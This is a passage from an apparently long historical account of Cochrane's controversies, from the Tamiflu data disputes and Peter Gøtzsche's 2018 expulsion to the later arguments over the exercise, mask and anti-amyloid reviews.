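Critics also said that Cochrane had diluted the benefit by counting everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have influenza. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues reanalysed nine trials using individual patient data from Roche, which had indirectly funded the work. Among infected patients, they found 44% fewer chest complications treated with antibiotics and 63% fewer hospital admissions in those given Tamiflu than in those given a placebo. Jefferson's team had deliberately avoided analysing only infected patients. Many infections were identified by a rise in antibodies, and the drug seemed to reduce antibody production. If so, selecting infected patients afterwards undoes the random assignment, because the treated and placebo groups are no longer alike. Doctors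 also usually have to prescribe before they know who is infected.

Later research mostly supported Cochrane's main points. In 2017 the World Health Organization demoted oseltamivir on its list of essential medicines. In 2020 Christopher Butler and colleagues reported on a publicly funded trial of 3,266 patients in Europe. Patients given the drug recovered about a day sooner, though they knew they were taking it. In 2023 Ryan Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials in outpatients and counted only patients with confirmed influenza, as the critics had wanted. They found no clear reduction in hospital admissions, but their result did not rule out a useful benefit (risk ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.47 to 1.27). It is less certain whether the drug helps people who are already seriously ill.

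### Without the power to compel

The Tamiflu reviewers had no company money, but they were determined after Hayashi's comment. They could publicly refuse to vouch for trials they had not seen, and this alone changed Cochrane's conclusion within five months. They could also compare a published article with any other material they obtained, ask regulators for documents under public law, and embarrass a company that had promised data and not delivered it.

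The reviewers had no legal power to make Roche hand over documents. They also could not repair the trials, and the full reports showed that nobody had properly diagnosed pneumonia in them. Nor could they control when the reports came out, which was long after the 2009 pandemic had ended and governments had bought their stockpiles. Much of what the team obtained existed as a complete set of documents only because regulators, who do have legal powers, had required companies to write it all down before selling the drug.

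In October 2014 the European Medicines Agency decided to start publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with new applications. Reviewers still had to request reports on older drugs.

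## 2018: the expulsion of Peter Gøtzsche and the split in the board

Peter Gøtzsche and Tom Jefferson had spent years pressing drug companies and regulators for the full records of trials. In July 2018 they and a colleague argued that a Cochrane review had missed nearly half of the trials it should have included. Two months later the Governing Board voted to expel Gøtzsche, and four of its members resigned in protest. His supporters thought Cochrane had silenced its best-known critic of the drug industry. The board said it had expelled him because his conduct had harmed colleagues and the charity for years.

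The argument had begun long before that review came out. Much of it was about how far the central office should control people who worked under Cochrane's name but were funded by others.

### Centres that ran themselves

Gøtzsche had directed the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen since 1993. Centres like his raised their own money, and their directors could stay as long as they liked. Hilda Bastian, another of Cochrane's founders, calls them "self-governing principalities" in a timeline of the conflict on her blog, Statistically Funny (2018). Bastian is not a neutral witness, because she had criticised Gøtzsche in public and had parted ways with Cochrane in 2012 or 2013 over open access to its reviews, but her timeline relies mostly on public records.

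Cochrane reviewed its strategy in 2008 and 2009 with the help of management consultants. Most of the people consulted wanted the leaders of Cochrane's groups to be more accountable, and one found it "bizarre" that nobody held them to account. The board accepted all 26 recommendations, including a system for appraising these leaders. In November 2012 Mark Wilson became chief executive, with instructions to strengthen the central office. He said Cochrane was a vast organisation "still being managed in an ad hoc hand-to-mouth sort of way".

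The central office then grew quickly. Newman (2019) reports in *Has Cochrane lost its way?* that Cochrane's income doubled in four years to more than £8 million. In 2015 the office took control of the team that developed RevMan, the program for writing reviews. The team had worked under Gøtzsche in Copenhagen, largely at Cochrane's expense. He opposed the change and tried unsuccessfully to get compensation for his centre. A year later Wilson drafted a new agreement that made the centres more accountable to him, and some of their directors were furious. Cochrane had also begun to appoint some board members instead of electing them all. In 2016 it created an elected Council to represent the different groups.

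Wilson had good reason to want more control, since review authors had complained for years that groups applied Cochrane's standards unevenly. But many people had joined an organisation that distrusted central control. Newman recalls that Iain Chalmers wore a T-shirt with the words "Challenge authority". A director whose salary came from the Danish government could also criticise Cochrane's managers without risking his job, which was a useful check on them.

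### Who may speak for Cochrane

The centres' freedom was a problem for everyone else who used the Cochrane name, because a newspaper reader could easily mistake an opinion from the "Nordic Cochrane Centre" for the finding of a Cochrane review.

This had caused trouble as early as 2001, when Gøtzsche and Ole Olsen were negotiating with Cochrane's breast cancer editors over a review of mammography screening. The two sides agreed to release part of it. On the day that part came out, Gøtzsche and Olsen published their preferred version in *The Lancet*, with "Cochrane review" in the title and without warning Cochrane. An editorial in the journal accused Cochrane of censorship. Cochrane's chair, Peter Langhorne, replied that its editors negotiated more than journal editors because they rejected a review only as a last resort. The full Cochrane version did not appear until 2006.

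Cochrane had been more relaxed about another of his papers that year, the study that found major problems in 15 of 52 Cochrane reviews. Gøtzsche remembers facing an aggressive "tribunal" over it. Bastian, who was at the Steering Group's meeting, thought that some people were too sensitive but that the matter ended amicably. The minutes record that every member supported the authors' freedom to publish. The group asked them only to mention what Cochrane was doing to improve quality.

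The quarrel became serious in January 2014, when Gøtzsche wrote in *Politiken*, a large Danish newspaper, that citizens would be far better off if all psychiatric drugs came off the market, because doctors could not handle them. The article began by describing research at the Nordic Cochrane Centre. Denmark's psychiatric society asked Cochrane's mental health groups what they thought of his claims, and Cochrane's leaders replied that he had not spoken for the organisation. Gøtzsche saw their letter as a threat to everything he had built up over 30 years. The board decided to write a spokesperson policy to make members distinguish their own views from Cochrane's.

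The policy did not settle much. In May 2016 Gøtzsche and several colleagues wrote to the European Medicines Agency, alleging maladministration in its handling of evidence on the HPV vaccines, which protect against cervical cancer. He used his centre's letterhead and signed as its director, and journalists asked Cochrane whether the complaint was official. Cochrane told him he had broken the policy but acknowledged that it needed to be more explicit, and soon amended it. The European Ombudsman later found no maladministration by the agency.

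Early in 2017 Cochrane's members elected Gøtzsche to the Governing Board with more votes than any of the other ten candidates. He had openly opposed the leadership, so the members knew his position when they voted. But joining the board made him a trustee, with a legal duty to put the charity's interests before his own views.

### How many HPV trials were missing

Cochrane published its review of the HPV vaccines on May 9, 2018. The review covered 26 trials with 73,428 women. The main benefit it examined was prevention of pre-cancer, abnormal changes in the cervix that can turn into cancer. It also found, with high certainty, that serious adverse events were no more common among vaccinated women than among the others.

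On July 27 the journal *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* published a critique by Lars Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson, *The Cochrane HPV vaccine review was incomplete and ignored important evidence of bias*. (This Jørgensen is not the one who led the 2006 comparison of drug reviews.) The critics had searched 45 trial registers, compiled an index of 206 studies and sent it to the Cochrane group responsible for the review. When they applied Cochrane's criteria to the index, 46 completed trials qualified, 20 more than the review included. Fifteen of the 20 were in the American register ClinicalTrials.gov, which Cochrane's reviewers had searched, but apparently not thoroughly enough.

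Cochrane's two most senior editors, Tovey and Soares-Weiser, investigated and replied on September 3. In *Cochrane's Editor in Chief responds to BMJ EBM article criticizing HPV review*, they conceded that the review had missed a few studies by concentrating on journal articles. But they said that adding the data made little or no difference to the main results, and that the critics had substantially overstated their case. In their full report, they counted five missed trials with usable data. In *Response to Cochrane editors* (2018), the critics complained that the editors had ignored several of their points, but admitted that they had forgotten to subtract the men in three of the trials.

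The journal's editors then checked the lists. Heneghan and Onakpoya (2018) explain in *Editors' Review of BMJ EBM's Analysis of Cochrane's HPV Systematic Review* that four of the critics' 20 trials were already in the review and one was probably not eligible. Cochrane's editors had found one trial that the critics had missed, so the total missing from the review came to 16.

| Who counted | Missing trials | Missing participants | Share of all eligible participants |
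|---|---|---|---|
| The critics, July 2018 | 20 | About 48,000, including some men | 40% |
| Cochrane's editors | 5 | 5,267 | 7% |
| The journal's editors | 16 | 25,550, the critics' revised figure | 26% |

The journal's published numbers imply that the review had missed 38% of the eligible trials and about a quarter of the women. Both shares are much larger than Cochrane admitted, but the share of women is far below the half that the critics had claimed. The two sides' counts differ partly because Cochrane's editors included only completed studies with available data. Heneghan declared that he had written 16 papers with Jefferson and shared a grant with him. He and Onakpoya judged the critique's title and conclusions justified, and their proposed correction still said that "possibly half of the participants" were missing, which does not fit the revised figure. The journal corrected the article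 in 2020 but did not retract it.

The critics' argument about the comparison groups was stronger than their arithmetic. No trial in the review gave its comparison group an inactive injection such as salt water. These women got either a hepatitis vaccine or the adjuvant, the aluminium compound that strengthens the body's response to the HPV vaccine. If the adjuvant causes harm, it will do so in both groups, and the trial will not detect it. Cochrane's authors defined "placebo" to include adjuvants and acknowledged the problem, but only after 7,500 words of discussion. They wrote only "placebo" in the table that most readers would consult.

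The critics were less convincing about the largest trial, PATRICIA. They added up every type of serious adverse event in the public register and got 1,046 in the vaccine group and 982 in the comparison group. The Cochrane review counted the women who had at least one such event, and found 835 in the vaccine group and 829 in the comparison group. A woman with three types of event appears three times in the critics' total, so Cochrane's method was better for estimating a woman's risk. The critics had a stronger point about three other trials, with a total of 21,441 women, whose published reports covered serious events only in the 14 days after a vaccination.

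They could also fairly ask why Cochrane's authors had not requested unpublished data, since Cochrane had learned from Tamiflu how much a journal article could leave out. The authors blamed a lack of time and resources, although seven years had passed since their protocol.

The critics later did their own systematic review, using nearly 60,000 pages of clinical study reports. Bastian (2020) compared its results with Cochrane's in *What the systematic review of HPV vaccine clinical study reports does, and does not, reveal*. The critics' risk ratio for pre-cancer was 0.81 and Cochrane's was 0.79, so using the reports had hardly changed the estimate of the main benefit.

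Cochrane published two new reviews in November 2025. For *What are the benefits and risks of different human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, the reviewers obtained clinical study reports for 33 of the 60 trials, as the critics would have wanted. In women vaccinated between 15 and 25, the vaccines reduced the risk of pre-cancer by 30% after six years. Serious adverse events were about as common with the vaccine as without it (risk ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.04). The trials were too short to show an effect on cancer itself.

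The other new review used studies of whole populations. Henschke, Bergman and Buckley (2025) report in *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates* that girls vaccinated by the age of 16 had an 80% lower risk of cervical cancer. They found no link between vaccination and a disorder of heart rate on standing up or a chronic pain syndrome, both of which the critics had wanted Cochrane to investigate. The studies were not randomised, but many compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones, so in those studies an adjuvant in the comparison group could not hide any harm. The critics were right that Cochrane should have searched harder, but the better searches did not support their suspicions about safety.

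### Counsel's review and the votes

The board was already dealing with Gøtzsche when the critique came out. People had complained about him, and he had complained about a member of senior management. In June 2018 Cochrane's legal advisers told the board that the issues raised "serious legal concerns", according to Cochrane's reply to its Iberoamerican network that October. The board appointed a senior independent lawyer to examine the complaints on both sides.

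Cochrane refused to release counsel's findings, citing confidentiality, and the people who described them in public all had a stake in the outcome. The board said that counsel had cleared the manager and others whom Gøtzsche had accused, finding that they had acted honestly. David Hammerstein, a board member who opposed the expulsion, wrote in *Trusted evidence for the common good of public health* that counsel had called the spokesperson policy "ambiguous" and had not recommended disciplining Gøtzsche. These accounts could both be accurate, because clearing the people Gøtzsche had accused does not establish that he had broken a rule.

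The board met on September 13, just before Cochrane's annual meeting in Edinburgh. Gøtzsche did not vote, which left 12 voting members. Eleven of them found that he had breached the code of conduct for trustees, and one abstained. A majority then voted that he should resign as a trustee. Six members voted to begin ending his membership of Cochrane, five voted against and one abstained.

Four of the five opponents resigned the next day: Hammerstein, Gerald Gartlehner, Joerg Meerpohl and Nancy Santesso. Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues (2018) explained in *Why we resigned* that board members had to defend every decision in public, and that the four could not do so in good conscience. Cochrane's rules required elected members to be in the majority, so two appointed members had to step down as well. Jefferson (2018) names them in *A post from Tom Jefferson* as Rae Lamb and Catherine Marshall.

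Gøtzsche could respond before the decision became final. On September 25 the six remaining members considered his response and voted unanimously to expel him. Cochrane's statement the next day called this a unanimous decision of the Governing Board. It did not mention the resignations, or that the first vote to end his membership had been six to five.

The statement also said that the board had ended his position as director of the Nordic centre. Jos Verbeek, who ran Cochrane's Review Group on occupational health in Finland, doubted that the board had the power to do this. In *Statement of Cochrane Work Review Group Editorial Base on recent developments*, Verbeek (2018) pointed out that the Danish government paid for the centre. Cochrane could take away its name and website, but only Gøtzsche's employer could remove him from his job. That autumn Rigshospitalet, the Copenhagen hospital that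 housed the centre, relieved him of his duties and put the deputy director in charge, according to Danish news coverage quoted in *Concerns about Cochrane*, an online forum thread.

### The board's case

Doctors who don't have time to check Cochrane's reviews can rely on them only if they trust the Cochrane name. When a director puts that name on a personal opinion, he uses the credibility of thousands of volunteers who have never seen it. The board argued that Gøtzsche had done this for years despite repeated warnings, and insisted that it objected to his conduct, not his scientific views.

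The board gave its fullest account in written answers to members on October 17. It cited a 2015 letter to the *British Medical Journal* in which Gøtzsche had passed on a suggestion that Cochrane's editors were protecting psychiatrists or the drug industry. In February 2018 a doctor had complained about a letter Gøtzsche had sent on his centre's letterhead. In March another doctor had raised concerns about his expert evidence in a serious criminal trial. His report carried Cochrane's letterhead and its motto, "Trusted evidence", although Cochrane does not do forensic psychiatry and had not endorsed his views. The board also accused him of making baseless allegations against colleagues and of publishing confidential documents on his website.

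Bastian's timeline supports the claim that the problem was old. In June 2015 Cochrane's leaders warned Gøtzsche that they could deregister his centre if he kept using Cochrane's name as he had. The HPV critique is also unlikely to have started the proceedings, since the board took legal advice in June 2018 and the critique came out at the end of July. At least three of the four trustees who resigned in protest must have voted that he had breached the code, since only one of the 12 voters abstained on that question and none voted against.

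Some of the board's examples were weaker. Gøtzsche had already apologised, grudgingly, for the 2015 letter. The board had expelled him partly for ignoring the spokesperson policy, but Cochrane itself admitted that the policy was unclear, and in October the board promised to make it easier to understand. The problem with the criminal trial was clear even without a detailed policy, because a court could easily have taken his opinion for Cochrane's.

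Gøtzsche's allegations against colleagues are harder to assess, because the board would not publish them. It had a duty to protect staff he might have accused falsely, but without publication members had to trust the board on one of the most serious charges.

### The case against the expulsion

Gøtzsche gave his side on September 14 in an open letter, *A moral governance crisis* (Nordic Cochrane Centre, 2018), written on his centre's letterhead with Cochrane's motto at the top. He wrote that Cochrane had become authoritarian and commercial, that its leaders talked about "brand" and "products" instead of collaboration, and that they avoided saying anything that might bother drug companies. He also wrote that the board now approved the central office's proposals without real scrutiny. He presented his expulsion, the first in 25 years, as part of this change.

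Hammerstein agreed with much of this. He wrote that board members received dozens of pages a few days before each meeting and could accept or reject the proposals but had almost no chance to amend them. The board replied that it received detailed reports and regularly appraised the chief executive. Either way, the members had elected Gøtzsche to challenge the central office, and the people he was challenging had reason to welcome his departure.

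Drug companies were not necessarily behind the expulsion. Hammerstein considered the industry the big winner but acknowledged that there was no "smoking gun" of direct influence. He found the timing suspicious because Gøtzsche had proposed in September 2017 to bar every author with a financial conflict of interest, and the leadership had stalled. But Cochrane tightened its rules in 2020, although it still let a third of a review team have conflicts. Its leaders would have had little reason to tighten them if they had expelled Gøtzsche to protect authors with company ties.

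The expulsion could have made Cochrane less pluralist even if there was no plot. One group told the board that it had posted a cartoon about Cochrane's policies on Twitter the year before, and that the communications department had asked it not to comment in this way. It now wondered whether the cartoon counted as "bad behaviour", for which the board had announced zero tolerance. The board replied but did not say whether it did. Gøtzsche could still write Cochrane reviews, so the expulsion did not keep his research out of the Library, but a less famous member without a government grant might well have decided to keep quiet. Board members also had to defend the board's decisions in public, and as a result a board that had split six to five lost nearly all its dissenters within a day.

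The most persuasive complaint is that the penalty was disproportionate. Eleven members agreed that Gøtzsche had breached the code for trustees, and the natural penalty for that was to remove him as a trustee. Only half of those voting supported expelling him from Cochrane as well. The board said it had exhausted all other options, but Verbeek could find no sign that anyone had tried mediation, which he thought might have limited the damage if it had started early.

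Gøtzsche was partly responsible for this. Cochrane's agreement with his centre let the directors of the other centres advise on a dispute, but the board said that he took the matter straight to the trustees, and that he at first opposed an independent review and insisted that only the board could decide.

The procedure was poor in other ways. Hammerstein says that Gøtzsche never defended himself in person and knew only that the board accused him of bringing Cochrane into disrepute. The board replied that he had several opportunities to put his case, both to counsel and afterwards. Both statements can be true if he did so in writing. But the same trustees brought the charge, judged it and heard his objections, and he had no outside body to appeal to.

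The board was also slow to explain itself, which unfairly left members guessing for weeks. When Verbeek asked for concrete examples at the annual meeting on September 17, Martin Burton, one of the board's two chairs, answered that they were still working on that. Hammerstein complained that the leadership had meanwhile used language associated with sexual harassment, and said there was no evidence for such an insinuation. None of the examples the board eventually published involved sexual harassment.

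Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and colleagues (2019) analysed both accounts in *Moral entrepreneurship, the power-knowledge nexus, and the Cochrane "crisis"* without siding with either. They argued that Gøtzsche's side judged reviews mainly by rigorous method and independence from industry, while the board's side also valued working relationships and discussion. This helps to explain why the two sides failed to address each other's arguments, but it does not show whether the board treated him fairly. The published evidence suggests that the board had good grounds to remove him as a trustee but much weaker grounds to expel him from Cochrane.

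### After the expulsion

Greenhalgh and colleagues report that almost 9,000 people signed an open letter to the Danish health minister in support of Gøtzsche. In *Update on expulsion of Peter Goetzsche*, Verbeek reports that 31 directors from Cochrane's Iberoamerican network asked the board to reconsider and that it refused. Only about 250 of the 11,080 members entitled to vote at Cochrane's annual meeting did so.

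Verbeek and others wanted the six remaining trustees to resign and stand for re-election. The board called this unnecessary and said the law did not allow it. It held elections only for the empty seats, and by December members had chosen four new trustees.

Gøtzsche complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, and put the complaint on his website. The board said it was also in contact with the regulator, and accused him of breaching other people's privacy by publishing the complaint.

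Cochrane had feared for its reputation, and opponents of vaccination used the dispute to attack its evidence. The board denied that the publicity had been disastrous. By its own figures, only a tenth of media mentions of Cochrane worldwide that September were about the expulsion, and two-thirds of the press enquiries came from Scandinavia.

The Danish centre was a more practical problem because its government grant also supported three Review Groups, and Cochrane had to negotiate with the health ministry and the hospital to keep them going. The programmers who maintained RevMan also still worked in Copenhagen, but Cochrane had owned the software outright since the 2015 transfer and expected their work to continue unaffected. Without that transfer, a dispute with one director could have interrupted the writing of reviews everywhere.

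### The rules Cochrane did not have

Cochrane had a code of conduct for trustees, and its articles of association let the board end a membership. Between them, these covered the two ends of the dispute. There was little in the middle to help a member and the central office resolve a quarrel before it reached a vote on expulsion. The board's answers in October acknowledged several gaps:

- Cochrane had no code of conduct for ordinary members, and no set procedure for dealing with a breach.
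- The spokesperson policy did not make clear when a director was speaking for Cochrane, for example about research that his centre had done outside it.
- Groups did not know who controlled their websites. The board said that Cochrane owned them all and could withdraw a leader's right to edit them.
- Many people who did Cochrane work had no contract with it, so the usual employer's rules on bullying did not clearly apply.

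Cochrane's Council sent the board a report on the affair on November 13. The same day, in its reply to 15 members who had raised wider concerns, the board asked the Council to advise on a code of conduct and on a better place for members to debate policy. In December the board's chairs, Koster and Burton (2018), thanked the Council for its report and agreed on three priorities with it.

The board was firmest about the groups. It wrote that Cochrane might once have been a "federation" of fairly autonomous bodies, but that this model was "no longer tenable". It said that signing a legally binding agreement would become an absolute requirement for any university or hospital that wanted to host a group under Cochrane's name, though it knew that parts of the network did not want this.

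## 2019 to 2026: disputes over individual reviews and how they were corrected

In October 2018, a few weeks after Cochrane expelled Peter Gøtzsche, news reports accused it of giving in to patients who wanted a review of exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome withdrawn. People were still arguing about that review in 2026. By then Cochrane's editors had faced two more public disputes, over masks and over drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and had handled each one differently.

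### Exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome

People with ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome) have lasting exhaustion that typically gets worse after effort. Cochrane's *Exercise as treatment for adults with chronic fatigue syndrome* summarises eight trials with 1,518 participants. After 12 to 26 weeks, people who had done exercise therapy rated their fatigue 3.4 points lower on a 33-point scale than people who had received usual care or relaxation (confidence interval 1.6 to 5.3). The authors were uncertain whether the improvement lasts. Only one trial provided figures on serious harm for this comparison, and they were too imprecise to show whether exercise therapy raised or lowered the risk, with a range from a seventh of the comparison group's risk to seven times that risk.

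Jo Edwards, an emeritus professor at University College London, says that exercise therapy seems to make patients worse, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands demand withdrawal of review article recommending exercise therapy* (2025). Patients in the review's eight trials also knew whether they were exercising and rated their own fatigue, so hope alone could have improved their scores. The review acknowledged a high risk of this bias in all eight trials.

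Patient advocates had been asking for fundamental changes to the review since 2015. Hilda Bastian's *It's a Start*, a post on the blog Absolutely Maybe, credits Robert Courtney, who died before Cochrane acted, and others who took over from him. Only the review's authors could revise it, but the editors could refuse to publish the revision. Virology Blog's *Trial By Error* reports that in November 2018 the editors rejected a revised version as inadequate and left the old one online.

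Cochrane also faced pressure from the other side. Colin Blakemore, a former head of the UK's Medical Research Council, warned that if Cochrane "capitulates" to small campaign groups, patients could lose a treatment that might help them. The Academy of Consultation-Liaison Psychiatry reproduced his remarks.

Cochrane published an amended version in October 2019. Karla Soares-Weiser, then Editor in Chief, announced at the same time that the review needed to be completely replaced because its question and methods dated from 2002. In February 2020 Cochrane appointed Bastian to lead an independent advisory group that would include patient organisations. She is therefore a party to this dispute, and Cochrane paid her for some of the work.

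The replacement never appeared. The table draws mainly on *Six Months Later* (Bastian, 2025) and *Some small changes for the better* (Candish, 2025), an update from the organiser of a petition against the review.

| Date | What Cochrane did | What readers of the review saw |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Published the amended version and promised a new review | Trials found up to May 2014, with a note about the planned update |
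| Mid-2024 | Responded favourably to a proposed note saying that the review was out of date and that nobody should use it | No such note |
| December 2024 | Cancelled the update | The same review, now dated 2024, with a note that Cochrane stood by its decision to publish |
| March 2025 | Rewrote the note for the second time | A note giving the 2014 search date and saying the update had been discontinued |

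Cochrane's *Update on 'Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome'* gives too little new research and too few resources as the reasons for the cancellation. The lack of resources is believable, since Cochrane had lost much of its UK funding and this review needed far more staff time than usual. The lack of new research is a weaker reason, because Soares-Weiser had wanted a new review to replace the outdated question and methods, whether or not there were new trials. Cochrane also mentioned the departure of key staff. Bastian replied that the project officer left in July 2022, and that Cochrane signed a contract with her in early 2024 to take on extra work.

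The advisory group learned of the decision the week before Christmas. Cochrane removed the web page with the group's public reports the same day, according to the group's open letter, quoted in Rheumatology Republic's *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in*. Mary Dimmock, who had worked on the new review, told The Sick Times that Cochrane "just pulled it with no consideration for the patients" (*Really pissed off*, 2025).

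### Withdrawal and editorial notes

By January 2025, more than 14,000 people had signed the petition to withdraw the review. Withdrawal would have been fairly easy a few years earlier, when Cochrane still withdrew reviews simply because they were out of date. Retraction Watch counted more than 500 reviews and revised versions that Cochrane had withdrawn or retracted since 2009. In July 2019, Cochrane stopped withdrawing reviews for being out of date, to match the rules of ordinary journals. Its *Withdrawing published content* now allows withdrawal only for serious error.

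Cochrane decided that none of the requests met that standard. Bastian agrees, although she thinks the review has "really severe problems". The new rule makes sense for journal articles, which readers expect to become outdated, but less sense for the Cochrane Library, because Cochrane tells readers that it regularly updates its reviews. Bastian reports that Cochrane has not withdrawn any reviews since 2020.

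The remaining option was the editorial note, a short text that editors attach to a review without changing it. Cochrane's policy lists four specific uses for these notes and a fifth, general one, to explain a review's "status or context". Bastian argues that the general use plainly covers a warning that a review is out of date. She found 27 notes added since the policy began, ten of which fit none of the four specific uses.

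Cochrane's *Editorial notes* says that a note usually comes with no new citation. The exercise review got one anyway, and Bastian says it is the only review to which this has happened. Cochrane told a patient forum that it had used "operational discretion". In February 2025 a Wikipedia page described the review as "updated in 2024". In June 2026, eighteen months after it had given the exercise review a new publication date without a new search, Cochrane rightly told its authors not to do this, because readers would think a review was up to date.

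Cochrane could reasonably stop paying for a project it could not afford, but lack of money doesn't explain why it would not label the review out of date, which would have cost almost nothing. According to *Cochrane responds to our 2023 complaints* (Candish, 2025), Cochrane did not answer the petitioners' 2023 complaints until February 2025.

The review's summary still says that treatment guidelines recommend exercise. The UK's NICE dropped that recommendation in 2021, and Bastian says that American and German guidelines no longer support it either. She checked 100 publications from 2024 and the first half of 2025 that cited the review, and 19 were about Long Covid, so the old evidence is now being cited in work on a new group of patients.

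Jackson (2026), in *A Normative Pragmatic Inquiry into the Volatility of Norms in Argumentation*, studied the published comments, replies and notes. She concluded that Cochrane had accepted damage to its reputation with readers to keep the trust of researchers, whom it needs as authors. This is plausible, because Cochrane depends on volunteers. Bastian accepts this conclusion only in part, because over the same years Cochrane had publicly criticised the researchers who wrote a much more famous review.

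### What the mask trials measured

Tom Jefferson, who had led the Tamiflu review, also led *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, which Cochrane updated in January 2023. The review covers handwashing, masks and other measures. Only six of its 78 trials took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

Nine trials with 276,917 participants compared surgical masks with no masks and counted illnesses resembling influenza or COVID-19. The pooled risk ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.09. The authors rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate and wrote that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference".

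But the trials had assigned people to be encouraged to wear masks, and many didn't wear them. In the community trial with the most weight, 42.3% of people in the mask group wore one, as did 13.3% of the comparison group. Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023) gives these figures. Suppose that a mask reduces its wearer's risk by a fraction $e$ and does nothing for anyone else. The trial would then find a risk ratio of

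$$RR = \frac{1 - 0.423e}{1 - 0.133e}$$

A ratio of 0.95 corresponds to masks that reduce the wearer's risk by about 17%. The lower end of the interval, 0.84, corresponds to a reduction of about half, and the upper end, 1.09, to an increase of about a third. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies one trial's figures to all nine, but it shows how a mask that works fairly well could look almost useless in a trial where most people don't wear it. An official deciding whether to run a mask campaign might still care more about the trial result than about $e$.

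### The statement and the authors' objection

Readers soon turned the finding into a much simpler claim. Bret Stephens's column in the *New York Times* was headlined "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing", and an article carried by the University of Nebraska's medical centre lists several similar headlines. Jefferson encouraged this reading by saying in an interview with Demasi (2023) that there was "just no evidence" that masks make any difference, although according to his own abstract, the trials' flaws made firm conclusions difficult.

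On March 10, 2023, Soares-Weiser published a statement calling "masks don't work" an inaccurate and misleading interpretation of the review. She said the results were inconclusive, apologised for wording in the plain-language summary, and said Cochrane was talking to the authors about changing the summary and abstract. UnHerd (2024), which takes the authors' side, reports, based on released emails, that another *New York Times* columnist, Zeynep Tufekci, had prompted the statement.

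Soares-Weiser was right that trials that encourage people to wear masks can't show how well a mask protects someone who wears it. But it was odd that she apologised for the sentence saying the authors were "uncertain" whether masks help, because the abstract's line about "little or no difference" was much closer to what the columnists had written.

The authors objected mainly to the procedure. In Trust the Evidence's *Still Open Season on Scientists*, they complained that the Editor in Chief had consulted none of them, and stressed that the apology was Cochrane's and not theirs. Thorsteinn's *The Cochrane story continued* reports that Jefferson told an interviewer the authors held the copyright and so decided "what goes in or out of the review". This gave them a strong position. The Editor in Chief could criticise the summary on Cochrane's website by herself, but Cochrane tried to get the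 authors' agreement before changing the review's text.

In June 2024, fifteen months after the statement, Cochrane announced that the changes would not affect the review's scientific integrity and that it no longer wanted them. Throughout that time, the review kept its original summary, even though Cochrane's website carried an apology for it.

In *Update on Cochrane Review of Masks*, Prasad accuses Soares-Weiser of treating this review differently because of politics. His team looked at other Cochrane reviews with negative conclusions and wide confidence intervals, and found that Cochrane had let the negative interpretation stand every time. If so, Cochrane was inconsistent, but the other reviews may have been the ones that needed correcting, because a wide interval is a poor basis for saying that a treatment doesn't work.

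Cochrane already had a comments system for this kind of criticism. According to The DisInformation Chronicle's *After Throwing Scientists Under the Bus for a Media Smearing, Cochrane Backtracks*, one scientist asked Soares-Weiser why she had not told Tufekci to use it. The system could be slow, because Review Groups still organised the replies and Cochrane usually published a comment only when the reply was ready.

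Cochrane changed how it handles comments a few months later. According to Cochrane's *Comments on published articles*, a central team now decides whether to publish a comment, and the review's authors are responsible for answering it. Comments can appear sooner, but editors no longer have to make sure that anyone deals with them. Bastian thinks this was a serious mistake. Her advisory group had identified more than 100 unaddressed criticisms of the exercise review, and that review's authors could decide whether to act on them.

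The process also worked badly for the mask authors. Bastian reports in *Values and Conflicts at Journals* that one of them submitted a comment alleging editorial mismanagement, and that Cochrane did not publish it. She says that the Library's oversight committee and Cochrane's ombudsman are both gone, and that the present Editorial Board can't settle disputes independently of the editor. Bastian was critical of the mask review and its authors were furious with its critics, but both sides could complain only to the people they were complaining about.

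### Pooling the Alzheimer's drugs

Cochrane published its most contested recent review on April 16, 2026. It covers antibodies that target amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, summarises 17 trials with 20,342 people who had mild symptoms. The drugs' manufacturers funded every trial, while Italian public bodies supported the review.

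The authors judged the drugs' effect after 18 months to be "trivial" on memory and the severity of dementia, and "small at best" on everyday functioning. Scans showed brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people who took the drugs, compared with 12 of every 1,000 who took a placebo. Most trials did not report how many of these people had symptoms from the swelling. The authors concluded that researchers should look for treatments that work differently.

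Critics responded within days. Fifteen of the 17 trials had tested drugs that failed or that companies later withdrew, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). Patients mostly want to know about two newer drugs, lecanemab and donanemab. In Manufacturing Chemist's *"Miracle" Alzheimer's drugs show no meaningful benefit*, Jason Karlawish, a professor of medicine and neurology at the University of Pennsylvania, called bundling the drugs together "odd".

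A pooled effect is a weighted average, so failed drugs pull it towards zero. To take invented numbers, if the newer drugs had a quarter of the weight and slowed decline by 2 points on some scale, and the rest did nothing, the pooled effect would be half a point. That would be the correct average for the group, but no drug in it would have that effect. Even so, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer's drugs 'probably' not effective* (2026) applied the word "trivial" to lecanemab and donanemab by name.

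One argument for pooling is that anyone who tests enough drugs will find some that look good by chance, and a reviewer who keeps only the successes will exaggerate what the approach can do. The failures are therefore relevant to whether removing amyloid helps patients. But Snyder, Tampi and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws*, point out that some of the antibodies do not clear amyloid, so trials of those drugs can't show that clearing it is useless. This is a strong objection to the review's advice on future research. It is weaker evidence that the two newer drugs help patients much, because that depends on the results of their own trials.

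Alzheimer's Disease International's *People living with dementia and their families need clear guidance* calls the review rigorous in many respects but warns that pooling can hide differences in risk as well as in benefit. Other critics thought 18 months was too short for a disease that progresses slowly. The review had already listed the short trials as a limitation.

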